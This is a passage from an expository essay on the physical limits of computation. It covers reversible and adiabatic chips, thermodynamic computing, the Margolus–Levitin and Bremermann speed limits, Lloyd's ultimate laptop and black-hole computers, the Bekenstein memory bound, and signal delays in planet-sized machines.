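New data is another source of heat. A machine that observes the outside world takes in bits that it couldn't have computed from what it already stored. It can compress the data, but once its memory is full, it must erase an old bit to store each new unpredictable one. Random numbers from a physical source have the same effect. The minimum power is small, about 3 milliwatts at 300 kelvin for 10¹⁸ such bits a second, and doesn't depend on how much calculation the machine does with each bit.

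Then there is friction, which in a chip means electrical resistance. A conventional logic gate charges a wire by connecting it suddenly to the full supply voltage V. If the wire's capacitance is C, this turns ½CV² into heat, whatever the resistance. An adiabatic circuit instead raises the supply voltage gradually, over a time t, so that the wire keeps up. The current is then CV/t, and with a resistance R the heat is:

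(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × (RC/t)

Charging a circuit gradually over a time t produces 2RC/t times the heat of charging it suddenly, where R is the resistance and C is the capacitance. A charging time of 20RC therefore cuts the heat by 90%, and 200RC cuts it by 99%. In practice, transistors leak current the whole time, so below some speed the extra leakage loses more energy than slower charging saves.

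The circuit can recover this energy only if it still has the information that put the charge there. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for reversible circuits, explains that the charge needs a conducting path back to the supply, which exists only if the circuit uncomputes the bit. Losing a bit therefore wastes the whole switching energy, which is far more than kT ln 2.

Norton's objection about thermal fluctuations also applies to reversible steps, since he thinks every reliable molecular-scale step must create entropy. Bennett's answer is a machine he calls a Brownian computer, which doesn't need every step to be reliable. Thermal motion carries it forwards and backwards through its program, and a weak force makes forward moves slightly more likely. If the force dissipates 0.1 kT per step, a seventh of the Landauer limit, forward moves are about 1.1 times as likely as backward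 ones, and the machine makes about 20 moves for each step of net progress. Only the end of the program needs a stronger push, to stop the machine from wandering back.

Bennett points out that the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA works in a similar way. This is decent evidence that Norton's minimum doesn't apply to every step of every computation, but much weaker evidence that anyone could build a fast general-purpose computer that works this way.

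### More chips, less energy

Running an adiabatic circuit at half speed halves the heat per operation. It also does half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Two such chips together do as many operations per second as the original on half the power. Hannah Earley, chief technology officer of the British start-up Vaire Computing, uses this example in an article by FirstPrinciples. More generally, running s times as many chips at 1/s of the speed divides the energy per operation by s, until leakage becomes the main source of energy loss.

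This works only if the job can be split up. A calculation in which every step depends on the previous one takes s times as long. AI is well suited to splitting because most of its arithmetic is many similar operations that can run at the same time. Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI says initial tests show*, reports that earlier projects tried to match ordinary processors, which are better at step-by-step work, and that the projects' slowness was a serious handicap.

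The extra chips also cost money. Cutting energy use a hundredfold this way would require 180 million H100-equivalents instead of the 1.8 million planned for Colossus 2. The price of the chips would probably limit the energy savings long before physics did.

### What people have built

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built prototype reversible chips in the 1990s. Michael Frank, who joined them as a doctoral student, has spent most of his career on such designs, including at Sandia National Laboratories, and now works with Vaire. *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, from Sandia News, reports results for one family of adiabatic circuits, but they come from simulations.

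*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell. DeBenedictis mainly blames the inductors, the coils that store energy between one operation and the next. Almost as much power flows in and out of a reversible chip as a conventional chip would consume, so if the coils lose a tenth of the energy on each cycle, the chip can save at most 90% of the energy, however good its logic is.

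DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which lose much less energy. He calculates that one superconducting layer could handle about 425 milliwatts at a billion cycles a second on a 4 × 4 millimetre chip that controls a quantum computer. The existing chip uses at most 165 milliwatts. A top AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers. These results come from calculations and simulations, and the small cryogenic chip is a much easier target than the AI chip.

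Vaire has measured energy recovery on its first test chip, Ice River. A resonator drives the chip's circuits, raising and lowering the voltage gradually and taking energy back on each cycle. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, summarising a report in EE Times, gives recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz. Each factor is the ratio of a conventional driver's power to the resonator's, so the savings are about 44% and 29%, compared with the 50% that simulations had predicted.

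The adder saved less energy, but it is the more relevant result because it does some logic. Both figures come from Vaire. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, Earley says that her team put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. Ice River shows that a chip made by an ordinary manufacturing process can recycle some of its energy, but not that a complete reversible processor would beat a good conventional one.

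Even a 50% saving would leave today's chips far above the Landauer limit. At 600 erasures per FLOP, an H100 dissipates about 400,000 times the limit for each bit it erases. For now, reversible computing is attractive in practice because it recovers some of this switching energy.

Superconducting circuits have come much closer, not counting the energy for refrigeration. But neither Tolpygo's shift registers, which only move bits, nor the niobium vortex of 2026 performs logic. Amir also notes that one of the vortex paper's three peer reviewers opposed the final version.

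### Computing with noise

Thermodynamic computing tries to save energy by using thermal noise as part of the calculation, whereas conventional chips suppress it. This suits tasks that involve choosing at random, with some outcomes likelier than others, as many AI systems do when they generate images.

A digital chip makes a random choice by generating random numbers and doing arithmetic on them. A thermodynamic computer can instead let noise move a circuit randomly between states, which would corrupt an ordinary memory. Once the circuit settles into thermal equilibrium, the chance of finding it in a state of energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), so making one of two states lower by 2.2 kT makes it about nine times as likely as the other. The designer sets the energies to match the desired probabilities and reads off the state.

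IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (July 2026) reported on a design from MIT and the company Extropic that could make certain AI computations up to 10,000 times more energy-efficient. The researchers have described and simulated the architecture, and a commercial chip seems years away. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025), by Stephen Whitelam, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, also uses simulation. It describes a physical system whose natural noisy motion turns random starting values into images.

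Chips now use so much more energy than the Landauer limit that a 10,000-fold saving wouldn't break it. The limit still applies because, although the noise itself takes no energy to produce, a machine that records a random bit and later overwrites it must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. The savings come from replacing a long digital calculation with a short physical process. They don't carry over to tasks that need exact arithmetic, so they don't justify multiplying a general ceiling on FLOP by 10,000.

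### When the limit is a ceiling

Machines that discard their intermediate results, as commercial chips do, cannot avoid the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures. That is about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at 64 bits or 6 × 10¹⁷ at 16 bits, though both figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction because the number of erasures per FLOP is uncertain.

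For computers in general, including any that a superintelligence might design, those FLOP figures are only a benchmark. Once its memory is full, a reversible machine at temperature T still has a minimum power of:

kT ln 2 × (unpredictable bits taken in per second + bits of error record per second)

The number of FLOP affects this formula only through the errors they cause. Anyone who uses the Landauer limit to cap FLOP per joule should therefore say that the cap assumes irreversible logic. To cap FLOP per joule for a reversible machine, they would need to estimate its error rate, its friction and how much hardware is available.

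## The maximum speed of a given mass

Even a frictionless, reversible computer couldn't run infinitely fast. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a physical system can change from one state to another, and the limit depends on the system's energy. Since mass is a form of energy, this suggests a maximum number of operations per second for each kilogram of matter.

### Bremermann's limit

In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived a maximum processing speed for a given mass from two physical relations. Einstein's E = mc² gives the total energy of a mass m. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty relation, the product of an energy ΔE and a time Δt can't be much smaller than Planck's constant h, or 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Bremermann took this to mean that telling apart two energies that differ by ΔE takes at least h/ΔE. A computer has to tell two states apart to process a bit, and their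 energies can't differ by more than the computer's total energy, mc². Each bit therefore takes at least h/mc², and the maximum rate is mc²/h. For one kilogram, this is about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second.

Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty relation. The physicists Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had shown that energy can be measured precisely in a short time. Bremermann's argument also concerned the energy needed to communicate a bit, not the energy needed to change one. On the correct reading, ΔE is the spread of energies within a quantum state, and Δt is the time the state takes to become clearly different.

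### Flipping one quantum bit

Two quantum states are orthogonal if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. The 0 and 1 of a readable bit must be orthogonal, so the time needed to go from one to the other limits how fast the bit can flip.

Take a quantum bit, or qubit, with two possible energies, 0 and 2E. A quantum state can combine both. Let the qubit's 0 and 1 be these combinations:

|0⟩ = (|low⟩ + |high⟩)/√2

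|1⟩ = (|low⟩ − |high⟩)/√2

The average energy is E in both cases. They differ only in phase, an angle that turns at a rate equal to the energy divided by ħ (Planck's constant divided by 2π). The phase of the low-energy part stays still, while that of the high-energy part turns through 2Et/ħ in a time t. Half a turn, or π radians, changes the plus sign to a minus and flips the bit:

2EΔt/ħ = π, so Δt = πħ/2E

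No other state with the same average energy can reach an orthogonal state faster. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that this takes a time Δt ≥ πħ/2E for any isolated quantum system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy. Suppose the system has energies Eₙ, measured from the lowest, with probabilities pₙ. After a time t, its overlap with the starting state has a real part Σpₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) and an imaginary part −Σpₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ). Both must be zero for the two states to be orthogonal. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the energies makes the cosine and sine terms vanish, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ and therefore t ≥ πħ/2E.

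Earlier bounds used the spread of energies instead of the average. They don't limit the speed of a machine with a fixed average energy, because its spread can be arbitrarily large.

The Margolus–Levitin bound allows 2E/πħ flips per second, which equals 4E/h. That is the rate for going back and forth between two states. For a long sequence of different states, Margolus and Levitin found a maximum of half that, or about 3 × 10³³ per second for each joule. Bremermann's flawed argument thus gave nearly the right number:

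| Version | Formula | Maximum per second for 1 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bremermann's limit | mc²/h | 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Margolus–Levitin, long sequence of states | 2mc²/h | 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Margolus–Levitin, two alternating states | 4mc²/h | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |

The energy in these formulas is the energy a computer holds while it works, not energy it consumes. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) points out that a reversible device can recover this energy, so the bound sets no minimum on the energy an operation consumes. Dividing a power station's output by πħ/2 would therefore be meaningless.

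The bound is also far from limiting today's chips. A gate that held only 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin, could flip up to 1.7 × 10¹³ times a second, about 9,000 times the clock rate of an H100. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, explain that conventional computers fall short of the bound because each gate moves millions of electrons. According to Lloyd, some quantum computers reach the bound but are slow because the energy in each gate is tiny.

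Approaching the limit at high energies may require a new kind of computer. In *Quantum Frequential Computing*, Woods (2024) considers machines that reach an orthogonal state with every gate. If the system that triggers the gates behaves classically, the maximum gate rate grows only with the square root of the power, so a hundred times the power allows ten times the speed. With quantum control, the rate can grow almost in proportion to the power. Woods proves that such machines are possible in theory, but a practical design is still far off.

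### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd's one-kilogram, one-litre computer has an energy of 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the Margolus–Levitin bound limits it to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Running more gates in parallel can suit a task better, but dividing the energy among them doesn't change this total. If N gates share the energy equally, each has E/N and performs at most 2E/(πħN) operations per second, so together they still perform at most 2E/πħ. A million gates, for example, would each run at a millionth of the speed of a single gate with all the energy.

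The total counts only if all the energy takes part in the computing. In an ordinary laptop, nearly all of it sits in the mass of the atoms and does no logic. Lloyd's computer would have to turn that mass into usable energy. To use as much memory as possible, its contents must also be able to take as many different states as possible, and for a given energy and volume this number is greatest in thermal equilibrium. Lloyd therefore models the contents as thermal radiation, whose energy in a volume V at temperature T is:

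E = π²V(kT)⁴/(15ħ³c³)

With 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules in a litre, the temperature is 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin, nearly 40 times that of the Sun's centre. Any matter inside would be a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. A box with 10,000 times the volume would lower the temperature only tenfold, because the energy depends on the fourth power of the temperature.

Even if someone could control this plasma, errors would make the machine unusable. It has to get rid of erroneous bits, and Lloyd assumes that it radiates them from its surface. A cube with sides of 10 centimetres at 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin radiates about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun. That radiation can carry off roughly 10⁴¹ bits per second. At 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, the computer can therefore make at most about one error per 10¹⁰ operations without overheating.

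At that error rate it would also need 4 × 10²⁶ watts to replace the energy it radiates, equivalent to replacing its entire mass more than four billion times a second. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

### A kilogram of ordinary matter

Lloyd also gives a lower figure, about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, for a kilogram of matter that stays ordinary matter. That kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stores one bit, and the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons carry out the logic operations, each bit can take part in about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

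The Margolus–Levitin bound shows why this rate is reasonable. A bit that flips 10¹⁵ times a second must hold 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the energy that Reilly and Lloyd give for a strong chemical bond. Much more energy per atom would start to break the material apart. Across 10²⁵ nuclei, the total is 1.7 million joules, less than half of what a kilogram of TNT releases. The other ceiling is ten orders of magnitude higher because it also includes the mass-energy of the nuclei.

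Even 10⁴⁰ operations per second is very optimistic because of heat. If each operation erased one bit at 300 kelvin, the kilogram would give off at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 100 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To keep its heat below a kilowatt, it could erase at most one bit in every 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. The 10⁴⁰ figure is therefore a ceiling for nearly perfect reversible computing, not an estimate of what a solid block of chips could do.

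### Black-hole computers

Compressing a one-kilogram computer leaves its total operations per second unchanged, because its energy is the same, but shortens the distance signals travel. In the one-litre computer, a bit can flip about 10¹⁰ times while a signal crosses the machine, so most of the work has to be parallel. The most compact possible computer is a black hole, which for one kilogram has a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ meters. A signal can travel around it in about the time a bit takes to flip, so every step can depend on the result of the previous one anywhere in the machine.

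Black holes evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation. If this radiation preserves information about what fell in, someone could in principle encode a problem in the matter that forms the hole and work out the answer from the radiation. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and perform at most about 10³² operations. The largest AI site of 2026 would take about three years to perform that many, counting each FLOP as 1,000 logical operations. As it evaporated, the black hole would release as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb.

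Reilly and Lloyd revisited the idea using newer theories of how black holes scramble and release information. They calculate that half of a black hole's energy is free energy, which can do useful work, and that the other half drives the random part of its radiation. This factor of two matters little here, but their result on errors is a much bigger problem for the idea. The number of operations a black hole of mass M performs over its lifetime grows as M⁴, but the information it can store grows only as M². To have room for the record of its errors, it must keep the error rate per operation below about (m/M)², where m is the Planck mass, 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms. A one-kilogram black hole must therefore make fewer than about one error in 2 × 10¹⁵ operations.

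Getting the answer out may be just as hard. For the first half of a black hole's life, its radiation looks completely random. Someone would have to collect all of it, wait for more, and then measure the whole collection together. Reilly and Lloyd cite arguments that unscrambling the radiation would take an enormous computation. They also find it hard to imagine how anyone could program a black hole, even in principle.

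Physicists disagree more about what the formula means for extreme objects such as black holes than about the formula itself. *Quantum-information bounds on black-hole evaporation and de Sitter expansion* (2025) cites work in which a simple black hole reaches the maximum rate of 2E/πħ exactly. But *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem* (2008) questions whether a proof for simple quantum systems without gravity justifies this kind of use, and proposes relativistic versions of the theorem.

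Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects prevent relativity from speeding up computing without limit. A user who accelerates away from a computer and later returns has aged less than the computer, so the wait for an answer seems shorter. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, the computer gets infinite time while the user waits for a finite time. But empty space feels hot to an accelerating user, so the heat that the user can survive limits the speed-up.

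Their limit rules out little besides infinite speed-ups. A user who can survive a temperature of 300 kelvin could in theory multiply the speed-up by e (about 2.7) some 10¹⁴ times in one second, at an acceleration of about 10²² times Earth's gravity. This only shortens the user's wait and does not make the computer run faster by its own clock.

### Jordan's objection

The Margolus–Levitin bound limits how fast a system can reach an orthogonal state. To derive a limit on computing from it, Lloyd must assume that each operation leads to an orthogonal state. The assumption holds for ordinary computers, which keep every intermediate result in readable bits, but a quantum computer can work with non-orthogonal states, which no measurement can reliably tell apart.

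Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, gives a one-qubit example. The state of a qubit is like an arrow that can point in any direction, and only opposite directions are orthogonal. Suppose the qubit receives a long string of 0s and 1s, and each 1 turns the arrow by a thousandth of a half turn. At the same control field strength, each small turn takes a thousandth as long as a full flip. The final direction depends on the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2,000. A measurement can always correctly rule out either 0 or 1,000 as the remainder, though it can't reveal the remainder itself. A conventional computer would have to flip at least one bit for every 1 in the string, so it would take a thousand times as long at the same field strength.

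*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) gives a method for running any quantum program quickly and with arbitrarily little energy. The design has a row of clock qubits, exactly one of which is 1. As the 1 moves along the row, the gates run in order, so its position records how many have run. In quantum mechanics, the 1 doesn't need a definite position, and Jordan spreads it out as a wave about as long as the whole program. The longer the wave, the less energy it needs.

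A spread-out clock would normally mix finished and unfinished work. To avoid this, Jordan adds idle steps before and after the program. The wave starts in the idle steps before the program and ends in those after it. The machine passes through only about three orthogonal states, however many gates the program contains. In a worked example where each set of idle steps is twice as long as the program, the program is complete at the final measurement with a probability of at least 88%.

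For a program of G gates, the ratio of clock speed to average energy grows in proportion to G and has no maximum, so energy alone can't limit the rate of computing. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports this result without dispute. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) notes that a computer that changes its state gradually may reach an orthogonal state only once, so the usual speed limits don't strictly bound its speed either.

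### What restores a limit

Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited computing speed, and he suggests further assumptions that could rule it out. One is a maximum strength for the interactions between qubits. If this strength is fixed, longer programs in his design don't run faster but use less energy relative to their speed. Raising the speed without limit at a fixed energy would require ever stronger interactions, so a maximum strength might restore the bound, though Jordan doesn't prove this. He also leaves open whether anyone could protect such a low-energy computer against noise.

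Limits on how densely qubits can be packed and how fast signals travel give a bound that is easier to calculate. A gate acting on two neighbouring qubits takes at least as long as light needs to travel between them. In a litre of ordinary matter with one bit on each of 10²⁵ nuclei, neighbours are about 0.46 nanometres apart, and light crosses that gap in 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. If all the bits work in pairs, the maximum is about 3 × 10⁴² operations per second. This is a few hundred times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, so Jordan's objection leaves limited room above 10⁴⁰.

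The same calculation works for the plasma. Lloyd gives its memory as about 2 × 10³¹ bits, which puts neighbouring bits 3.6 × 10⁻¹² metres apart. Light crosses that gap in 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and the maximum is about 9 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, close to Lloyd's 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. The figure of roughly 10⁵⁰ therefore holds as an order of magnitude for a one-litre computer, but it depends on the density of bits and the speed of light as well as on energy. A denser machine would have a higher maximum by this method. Jordan warns that the method may fail altogether where quantum gravity matters, as it does in a black hole.

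### Multiplying by the mass of a planet

Multiplying the Earth's mass, 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, by Bremermann's limit gives about 8 × 10⁷⁴ bits per second, which is commonly mistaken for the computing available. To reach that rate, somebody would have to turn the whole planet into energy and control every part of the resulting fireball. In *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation*, Michael Frank (2005) rightly describes even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer as a hypothetical limiting case.

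Even the figure for ordinary matter gives an unrealistic estimate for the Earth, 6 × 10⁶⁴ operations per second. If only one in 10²⁰ of those operations erased a bit at 300 kelvin, the heat would be about ten million times the sunlight that reaches the planet. *GATE* starts from energy and waste heat instead of mass, and estimates about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP/s for the Earth. That is more than 40 orders of magnitude below the Bremermann product, even after allowing for the many bit operations in a FLOP.

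Bremermann's limit is better suited to showing what a conventional computer can't do, which is how Bremermann used it in his argument about exhaustive search. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the limit, would take about 40 million years to perform 10⁹⁰ bit operations.

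## The maximum memory, and the delay across a large machine

A fast computer also needs somewhere to keep its data. The ultimate limit on memory is the Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein published in 1981. For a sphere of radius R and total energy E, counting the energy of its mass, the number of bits I obeys:

I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

For one kilogram, the bound is 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per metre of radius. A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so a kilogram in that volume can hold at most about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

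### A box on a string

The bound grew out of a puzzle about black holes. When matter falls into one, its entropy disappears from the outside world, which would break the second law of thermodynamics unless the black hole has entropy too. Bekenstein proposed in 1972 that a black hole has entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface past which nothing can return. The second law then holds if the horizon always grows enough to make up for the lost entropy.

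Bousso (2018), in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, describes the thought experiment that tests this. Suppose someone wants to drop a box full of entropy into a black hole while making the black hole grow as little as possible. They lower the box slowly on a string, and its weight does work at the top. The closer the box gets to the horizon before they let go, the more of its energy they recover. At the horizon they would recover all of it, so the entropy would be gone and the black hole wouldn't have grown.

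The size of the box prevents this. If its radius is R, its centre can't get closer to the horizon than R without the bottom going in. For a black hole of mass M, the box then still adds a mass of ER/4GM, where G is the gravitational constant. Each unit of added mass raises the black hole's entropy by 8πGkM/ħc, so the total increase is:

(8πGkM/ħc) × (ER/4GM) = 2πkRE/ħc

If the box held more entropy than this, dropping it into the black hole would break the second law. Dividing by k ln 2 converts the bound to bits. G and M cancel out, so the bound should also apply to a box that never goes near a black hole.

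### Is the bound true?

William Unruh and Robert Wald argued in 1982 that the second law doesn't need such a limit. A box hanging just outside a horizon sits in thermal radiation, which is hotter closer to the horizon and pushes the box upwards, as water pushes up a cork. Lowering the box therefore yields less work than Bekenstein assumed, and the black hole gains enough entropy to satisfy the second law whatever the box contains. The second law therefore doesn't imply the bound, though the bound could still be true for other reasons.

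Some systems also seemed to violate the bound. Quantum fields in some cavities have negative energy, called Casimir energy, so the formula gives a negative maximum entropy even though the actual entropy is zero. Bekenstein replied that E must include the cavity's walls, whose energy more than offsets the Casimir energy. Bousso notes that this risks making the bound trivial, since almost nothing could come close to it. Another worry was the number of particle species. If nature had more species, a box with one particle of unknown species would have more entropy but no more energy, so enough species would seem to break any bound.

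Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, resolved much of this by defining the terms properly. In quantum field theory, even a region of empty space has entropy, because it is entangled with its surroundings. Casini subtracts this vacuum entropy and counts only the excess. He treats energy similarly. He writes the vacuum state of the region as e^(−K), up to a constant, so that K plays the part of energy divided by temperature. For an object at a distance R from a flat boundary, K exceeds its vacuum value by about 2πRE/ħc. The bound then becomes:

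S(object) − S(vacuum) ≤ K(object) − K(vacuum)

The right side minus the left side is the relative entropy of the two states, which measures how distinguishable they are. It is zero when the states are identical and positive otherwise, which proves the bound. Extra species don't violate the bound because they also raise the vacuum's entropy, and the difference between the two states' entropies stops growing.

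This proof doesn't involve black holes. *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) concludes that the bound relies only on quantum mechanics and special relativity, and Casini finds that the bound adds no new constraint to quantum field theory. Unruh and Wald were therefore right that known physics was enough, though an inequality of the kind Bekenstein proposed does hold. Casini's version is an odd measure of memory, however, because both sides of the inequality can be negative, as *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) points out.

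A limit on entropy also doesn't automatically limit every kind of information. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the idea of a general limit on information "folklore rather than established fact". They consider a sender who can act anywhere in space and a receiver who accelerates. The acceleration cuts the receiver off from part of space and makes the vacuum look like thermal noise. The sender chooses which of d particle species to excite. Ordinary bits and qubits sent this way obey the bound that applies to the receiver.

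Zero-bits don't obey the bound. A zero-bit is a weaker quantum resource that lets the receiver check a guess against the message but not read the message. The channel can carry log₂ d zero-bits no matter how strong the noise is, so the number grows without limit as species are added. The bound does apply to zero-bits if the sender is confined too.

None of this offers a way to build a bigger ordinary memory. A computer must be able to write and read its data within a finite machine. For such data, the Bekenstein bound is as firm as quantum field theory, although its exact numerical factor depends on the shape of the region. However, the bound is far too high to be a good guide to computing.

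### One kilogram in one litre

| What the figure assumes | Maximum memory (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| Bekenstein bound | 1.6 × 10⁴² |
| All the mass turned into thermal radiation | 2.1 × 10³¹ |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atom | about 10²⁵ |

Lloyd calculated the middle figure. A memory's capacity in bits is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2, and the entropy of thermal radiation is 4E/3T. For the energy and temperature of his one-kilogram computer, this gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, or one bit for every 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

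The Bekenstein bound would allow a bit for every 6 × 10⁻²⁶ joules, about a thirtieth of the energy of a photon whose wavelength equals the width of the sphere. Few waves that long fit inside, and adding more photons to the same wave creates few new states. Storing a lot of data therefore requires shorter waves, whose photons have much more energy. This is why the thermal figure grows only as (RE)^(3/4), while the bound grows as RE. Lloyd calculates that having 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise the memory only tenfold.

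The gap is just as wide for small objects. Sandberg (1999) calculates in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that the bound would allow about 4 million bits in a hydrogen atom. Experiments have stored data on individual atoms, but only about one bit on each.

One bit per atom is the most useful of the three limits, because the memory stays solid. Sandberg cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler that needs about ten atoms per bit, including the parts that read the data, which would give roughly 10²⁴ bits per kilogram. An H100's 80 gigabytes are 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits, so a kilogram of Drexler's memory would hold more than 10¹² times as much. Lloyd thinks engineers may get closer to the limits on memory than to those on speed.

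Reading all 10²⁵ bits through one connection at 10¹² bits a second would take about 300,000 years, so the machine would need an enormous number of connections working at once. Errors also use up memory. Reilly and Lloyd show that the low-entropy memory a computation needs grows in proportion to its length, however rare errors are, because the machine needs fresh bits to correct them. Suppose the kilogram ran at 10⁴⁰ operations per second, Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, and made one error in 10²⁰ operations. If it couldn't get rid of its error record, the record would fill all 10²⁵ bits in about 25 minutes.

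### Why a small black hole has so little memory

Only black holes reach the Bekenstein bound. But the bound is proportional to radius, and a one-kilogram black hole is far smaller than a proton, so it can hold just 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about the combined memory of 60,000 H100s.

A black hole's radius is proportional to its mass, so its memory grows with the square of the mass. A black hole with the same radius as the one-litre sphere would weigh about seven times as much as the Earth and hold about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits. Nothing of the same volume can hold more data, but a given mass can hold much more if it is spread out, although the machine eventually becomes inconveniently large.

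### Crossing time and switching time

Light takes about 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth and about 1,000 seconds to cross the Earth's orbit. Real signals across the Earth take longer because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, and cables go around the planet instead of through it.

How much a delay matters depends on what the machine could have done in the meantime. Lloyd divides the time a signal takes to cross a computer by the time a bit takes to flip. The table applies this ratio to several machines, using the clock tick of an H100 (5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds) as the switching time for the first four:

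| Machine | Crossing time at the speed of light | Crossing time ÷ switching time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip 3 centimetres wide | 10⁻¹⁰ s | 0.2 |
| Data centre 1 kilometre wide | 3 × 10⁻⁶ s | 6,000 |
| Machine as wide as the Earth | 0.042 s | 8 × 10⁷ |
| Machine as wide as the Earth's orbit | 1,000 s | 2 × 10¹² |
| Lloyd's one-litre computer | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ s | 10¹⁰ |
| One-kilogram black hole | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ s | 0.2 |

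If every step needed a result from the far side of an Earth-sized machine, each part would wait 80 million ticks between steps. To stay busy, each part needs 80 million ticks' worth of work that doesn't depend on that result, so large machines have to work in parallel. Faster switches increase the amount of independent work needed, because halving the switching time doubles the number of ticks in the delay.

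The ratio also helps explain the huge gap between the Bekenstein bound and real memories. For a machine that runs at the Margolus–Levitin maximum, the Bekenstein bound divided by the number of bits in use is about seven times Lloyd's ratio. *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem* reaches a related result, that the number of operations a system can perform while a signal crosses it is at least of the order of the number of bits it can store. A machine running at the maximum speed could store close to as many bits as the Bekenstein bound allows only if its ratio were near 1, and the only such machine Lloyd considers is a black hole.

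### Planet-sized computers

Sandberg looks at what it would take to build a "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet. Packing the parts tightly shortens the delays between them, but gravity, heat and wiring limit how tightly they can be packed.

Gravity sets a maximum size for solid matter. A diamond sphere with a radius of more than about 9,760 kilometres would crush the chemical bonds at its centre. Halving the density would allow twice the radius and four times the mass, but would also double the delay.

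Heat is a tighter limit, because a sphere produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. Sandberg calculates that at 1,000 kelvin, a sphere that produces one watt per cubic metre can have a radius of at most 170 kilometres. At the same temperature, a sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres can produce only about 0.02 watts per cubic metre, while a human body produces well over 1,000. Radiators outside the sphere would help, but their pipes would take up room.

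His main example, Zeus, is a diamond sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processors are 0.3 millimetres wide, and each has about 100 links to others. Only one link in a hundred is long-range, and each long cable is about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, but the long cables still take up about 2,200 times as much room as the processors. The processors form a layer 1,350 metres deep at the surface, and the rest of the sphere is wiring.

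Sandberg's total of 5 × 10³⁷ processors can't be right, since a layer that deep has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸. At his switching time of a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds), that many processors could still perform 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second. But at its temperature of 4 kelvin, Zeus can radiate only 10¹⁰ watts into space, ten times the power capacity of the largest AI site of 2026. It can therefore erase at most one bit for every 200 million operations, which requires nearly perfect reversible computing.

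Spreading the machine out solves the cooling problem. Sandberg's second design, a cloud of computers around a star, can erase about 3 × 10¹³ times as many bits per second as Zeus, but the average delay between distant parts rises to 11 minutes. Making the machine denser doesn't necessarily help. His third design uses nuclear matter and is only about 100 kilometres in size, but it switches so fast that the delay between its parts is even longer when measured in switching times.

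### One mind or many

Sandberg estimates that the ratio is about 1 for the human brain, because a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire and a nerve signal crosses ten centimetres in the same time. The mind as a whole needs at least a tenth of a second to act, during which light travels 30,000 kilometres. He takes this distance as the maximum size of a human-like mind that runs at human speed. An Earth-sized machine would fit within this limit, but one as wide as the Earth's orbit would be 10,000 times too large.

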